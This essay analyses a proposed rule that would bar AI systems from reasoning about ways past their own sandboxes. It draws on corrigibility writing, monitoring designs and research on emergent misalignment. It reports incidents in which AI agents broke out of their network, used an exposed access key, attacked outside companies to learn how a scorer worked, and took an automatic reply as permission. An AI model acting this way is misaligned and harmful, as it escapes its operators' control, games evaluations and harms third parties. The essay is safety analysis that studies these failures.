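Rules on content, users and places control who gets an AI's attack reasoning. They do much less to stop an AI from applying that reasoning to its own sandbox. One proposal for this problem is that a safe AI should never look for ways around the restrictions its operators have placed on it. This rule seems unlikely to hinder defenders much, since few of them need an AI to break out of its own sandbox.

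### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the general idea the non-adversarial principle. Under this principle, designers should build an AI that never comes into conflict with its operators. For example, designers who don't want an AI to reach the internet should first ask how to build one that wouldn't try, and only then how to cut the connection.

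One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that an AI searching for an exit is safe only if the search fails, so the designers must have blocked every exit it could think of, including some that no person has imagined. His other reason is that the designers started the search themselves. If a program they built is working against them, they have already made a mistake, even if it finds no exit. He would still cut the connection as a backup, much as a nuclear power station has a containment building although nobody plans a meltdown.

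He also explains why the principle is hard to apply. An AI can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off, so a capable search for ways to fetch coffee will tend to include ways to stay on. If the designers rule out one of these, the search may return a close substitute. He considers this problem unsolved.

In 2022, Yudkowsky challenged readers of *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* to list the properties of a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. His own list from that year goes further than the non-adversarial principle. Under it, the AI should learn only what its task requires, keep its reasoning about separate subjects apart, and avoid modelling other minds. He had in mind an AI built for one limited task. Threat modelling requires thinking about what criminals know and want, so an AI that followed the whole list would do it poorly.

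Barring an AI from reasoning about attacks on its own safeguards is much narrower than banning all reasoning about attacks. It also differs from a rule against unauthorised attacks, which restricts the AI's actions but not its reasoning.

| Rule | Study a client's sandbox for flaws | Study its own sandbox for flaws | Break into a stranger's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack reasoning | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
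| No reasoning about ways past its own safeguards | Allowed | Forbidden | Not covered |
| No unauthorised attacks | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Yudkowsky's principle would also cover the last column if the operators objected to the break-in, because the AI would then be in conflict with them. But a developer who adopted only the narrower exclusion would need another rule to protect strangers.

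### Predicting an attack without choosing it

Planning a defence can involve two searches. An inner search finds the attacker's best route past each possible defence, and an outer search picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss, as in the min–max formula for threat models. Similarly, a chess program works out how its opponent could capture its queen, but only the opponent can choose to make that capture.

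A security planner could have the same structure. Its inner search could consider any attack, but its outer search could choose only from a list of permitted defences, such as installing a patch or cancelling a stolen key. The planner could therefore carry out only the defences on that list, whatever attacks it predicted.

The list would have to leave out changes to anything that restrains the AI, even changes with a good defensive reason. For example, removing a faulty monitoring program may be a sensible defence, since an intruder could exploit the fault. But if that program watches the AI, removing it also loosens the AI's restrictions.

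The designers could also have the inner search return only a number, such as the expected loss after each defence, so that the outer search never received instructions for an attack. A number is enough for choosing between two firewalls but not for repairing one. To correct the folder check in plexus-utils, a programmer had to know what kind of file name got past it. For work like this, the inner search has to pass the attack itself to the outer search.

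On a strict reading, Yudkowsky's principle also rules out the inner search when its target is the AI's own sandbox, because one program would still be searching for a way out even if another used the results only for repairs.

A trained language model has no such visible parts. The same parameters can produce "an attacker would try the side door" and "I will try the side door", and no separate component marks one as a prediction and the other as a plan. Training can make the second sentence less likely, but the model contains no list that developers can check.

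They can instead put the list in the software around the model. The model may then write about any attack, but the software runs only permitted actions. OpenAI offers something like this in its programming tool, where a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, according to OpenAI's technical report. But the reviewer is one more safeguard, a backup in Yudkowsky's terms, and it does nothing to stop the model from looking for a way past it.

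### Three targets

The exclusion is easiest to apply when the target is a stranger's web server. The server doesn't restrain the AI, so the AI can study it as thoroughly as any other tester, and defenders lose nothing. But the exclusion doesn't require the owner's consent. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent internet access during training and set it a task that depended on a missing file. According to the technical report, the agent tried to find the file by using a Hugging Face user's access key that somebody had exposed online, which didn't require it to escape from anything.

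It is harder for an AI to avoid reasoning about attacks on its own safeguards when it tests a client's sandbox of the same type as its own. If it finds a way out of the client's sandbox, the same flaw probably exists in its own, so it has learned how to escape without doing the forbidden search of its own sandbox. To realise this, it only has to know what type of sandbox it is running in, and it needs to know that anyway to tell which sandbox to leave alone.

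A developer could reduce the overlap by running the AI in a different sandbox product from the one it tests, though different sandboxes often share parts, such as the Linux kernel. The developer could also repair the flaw in its own copy before giving the AI another task, but until then the AI would know about an unrepaired flaw in its own sandbox.

Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet, is an ordinary example of this overlap. Other companies use it too, and any of them might want an AI to check it for flaws. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026), its models found further flaws in Artifactory after the attack, and the company reported them to the manufacturer. Those reports could help every customer, but they came from studying a product that had recently separated OpenAI's own agents from the internet.

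The last target is the infrastructure the AI runs on, where the exclusion applies in full. OpenAI, however, says in its technical report that it has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws, and that it is developing tools for the models to test its research environments regularly. It argues that networks change constantly and that attackers will use AI to find any mistake quickly. If OpenAI is right, a developer that excludes its AI from this work leaves its own network less thoroughly tested than its customers'.

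### Which safeguards are its own?

A developer could list the excluded safeguards. A list written before the attack would surely have included the sandbox and the network rules, but it might have left out Artifactory, whose main job was to supply software packages. Artifactory became a safeguard because it was one of the few things the agents could reach, and the developer would have had to realise that to list it.

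A broader definition would cover anything whose failure would let the AI do what its operators meant to prevent. That includes Artifactory, the operating system, the encryption libraries, the cloud provider's login page and the help desk that resets administrators' passwords. Defenders elsewhere depend on many of the same products. An AI that could not examine any of them would be much less useful, and the exclusion would start to resemble the general ban it was supposed to avoid.

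One reply is that somebody else should defend this part. People could do it, but a company that reserved the work for them would have to pay for more of their time or accept that they would miss more. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route that a model found through their research platform.

A second AI could do it instead, with each AI checking the other's safeguards. The part that neither may examine is then whatever they have in common:

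unchecked part = safeguards of the first AI ∩ safeguards of the second AI

Suppose, with invented figures, that two AIs each depend on 40 components and share 25 of them. Each AI can check the 15 that only the other uses, which leaves people to check the shared 25. Running the AIs on entirely different systems would reduce the overlap but cost more.

The arrangement also fails if the second AI tells the first what it has found. OpenAI had meant to isolate the July agents from one another, but many shared what they found, even when it didn't help with their own tasks. A developer would need the second AI to report to people through a channel that the first couldn't read.

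An AI that knows nothing about its own restrictions is also less able to notice when they fail. Early work on corrigibility listed a tendency to repair safety measures, or at least to tell the programmers when one breaks, as a sign of a corrigible AI. An AI can report an obvious fault that it comes across without searching for faults. But it may not recognise a subtler one unless it works out what the fault would allow, which is the reasoning that the exclusion forbids.

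### Does training on flaws change a model's motives?

Even if a developer could define the boundary, practice at attacking other systems' safeguards might make an AI more inclined to attack its own. Betley, Tan and colleagues tested a related kind of spillover in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the model supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

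On eight selected questions, the copy gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave people, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen beforehand, the copy gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. This copy didn't give misaligned answers to the selected questions. Both copies learned to write the same flaws, so the difference came from the purpose that the examples implied. A developer may therefore be able to teach a model about flaws without making it misaligned, if the training makes the legitimate purpose clear.

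The experiment is only indirect evidence about an AI's own safeguards. Writing insecure code is a different skill from escaping a sandbox, and the questions tested the model's opinions and advice, not whether it would stay inside a sandbox. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. Its other misaligned answers also appeared almost only with the trigger, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

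OpenAI found a more direct form of spillover when it reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no setting for it. The agent gave itself wider powers on its machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. According to the technical report, this kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

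Neither the exercise nor a spreadsheet task in May had anything to do with security. In the spreadsheet task, an agent that couldn't open some linked files tried to reach the internet by breaking into Artifactory. This is close to what Yudkowsky's coffee example predicts, since the agents looked for ways around restrictions that kept them from an ordinary goal. Removing exploit practice from the training might have left them less skilled, but the training would still have rewarded them for getting past obstacles.

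### What the July agents were pursuing

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' reasoning. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

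The agents were assigned to exploit known flaws in test programs. Wijk and colleagues found that most attacked mainly to get information about the automatic scorer that would mark their work, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI both said that the agents were after the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

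| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier records were the main reason for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

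The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for a way to fool it. They broke into another company's systems largely to learn about this check, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up.

Impossible tasks were a major factor. OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

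Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in.

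So the agents could tell which systems they had permission to attack, at least when they considered it. But an AI that can identify its own safeguards may still decide to bypass them. A rule that ruled out such plans would have helped OpenAI more than a better description of the boundary. It would also have protected Hugging Face in this case, because the agents had to get out of OpenAI's network to reach it.

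The evidence has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. The agents' written reasoning may not show everything that influenced them.

OpenAI later built a test of how often its models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Those changes presumably didn't affect the model's skill, so the drop suggests that what a model attempts depends heavily on how people set it up. A hundredfold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven, but even a few agents might be enough to find an opening, since a single agent found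 the one that hundreds of others then used.

### Attacks outside the permitted scope

AISI found related behaviour in its own tests in July. Models with access to the live internet took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions came from a few connected patterns of behaviour rather than 19 separate cases. According to IT Brief UK, AISI's explanation was that the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective through routes its operators hadn't expected.

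In September, AISI published a test that measured how often this happens. It gave models a security task in a simulated environment and counted the runs in which they completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. The targets were outside the task. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates:

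| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

These rates combine willingness with skill:

rate of completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both newer models tried in 30 per cent of runs, their rates would mean that Astra succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 21 per cent. The gap could then come entirely from skill, and Astra later completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which Sol never did. But AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two models, which suggests that it was also more willing to try.

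OpenAI says its own tests show Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right. A model may follow most restrictions more reliably than its predecessor but do worse in one kind of situation, and AISI used information from earlier incidents to decide what to look for. The models may also have noticed that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, though it thinks Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

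None of this requires an AI to look for ways past its own sandbox. The targets belonged to simulated strangers, so a model could obey the exclusion and still carry out the attack. OpenAI treats criminals' use of Astra and unauthorised action by Astra as separate risks that each need safeguards. Unauthorised action may involve an AI breaking out of its own restrictions or misusing the access its operators gave it.

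Clearer instructions helped, but even after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

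Requiring an AI to ask for permission protects other people only if it has to wait for an answer before acting. A developer could have the software block any out-of-scope action until a person approves it, and treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal. The AI could then keep reasoning about attacks while a person decided whether to let it carry one out.
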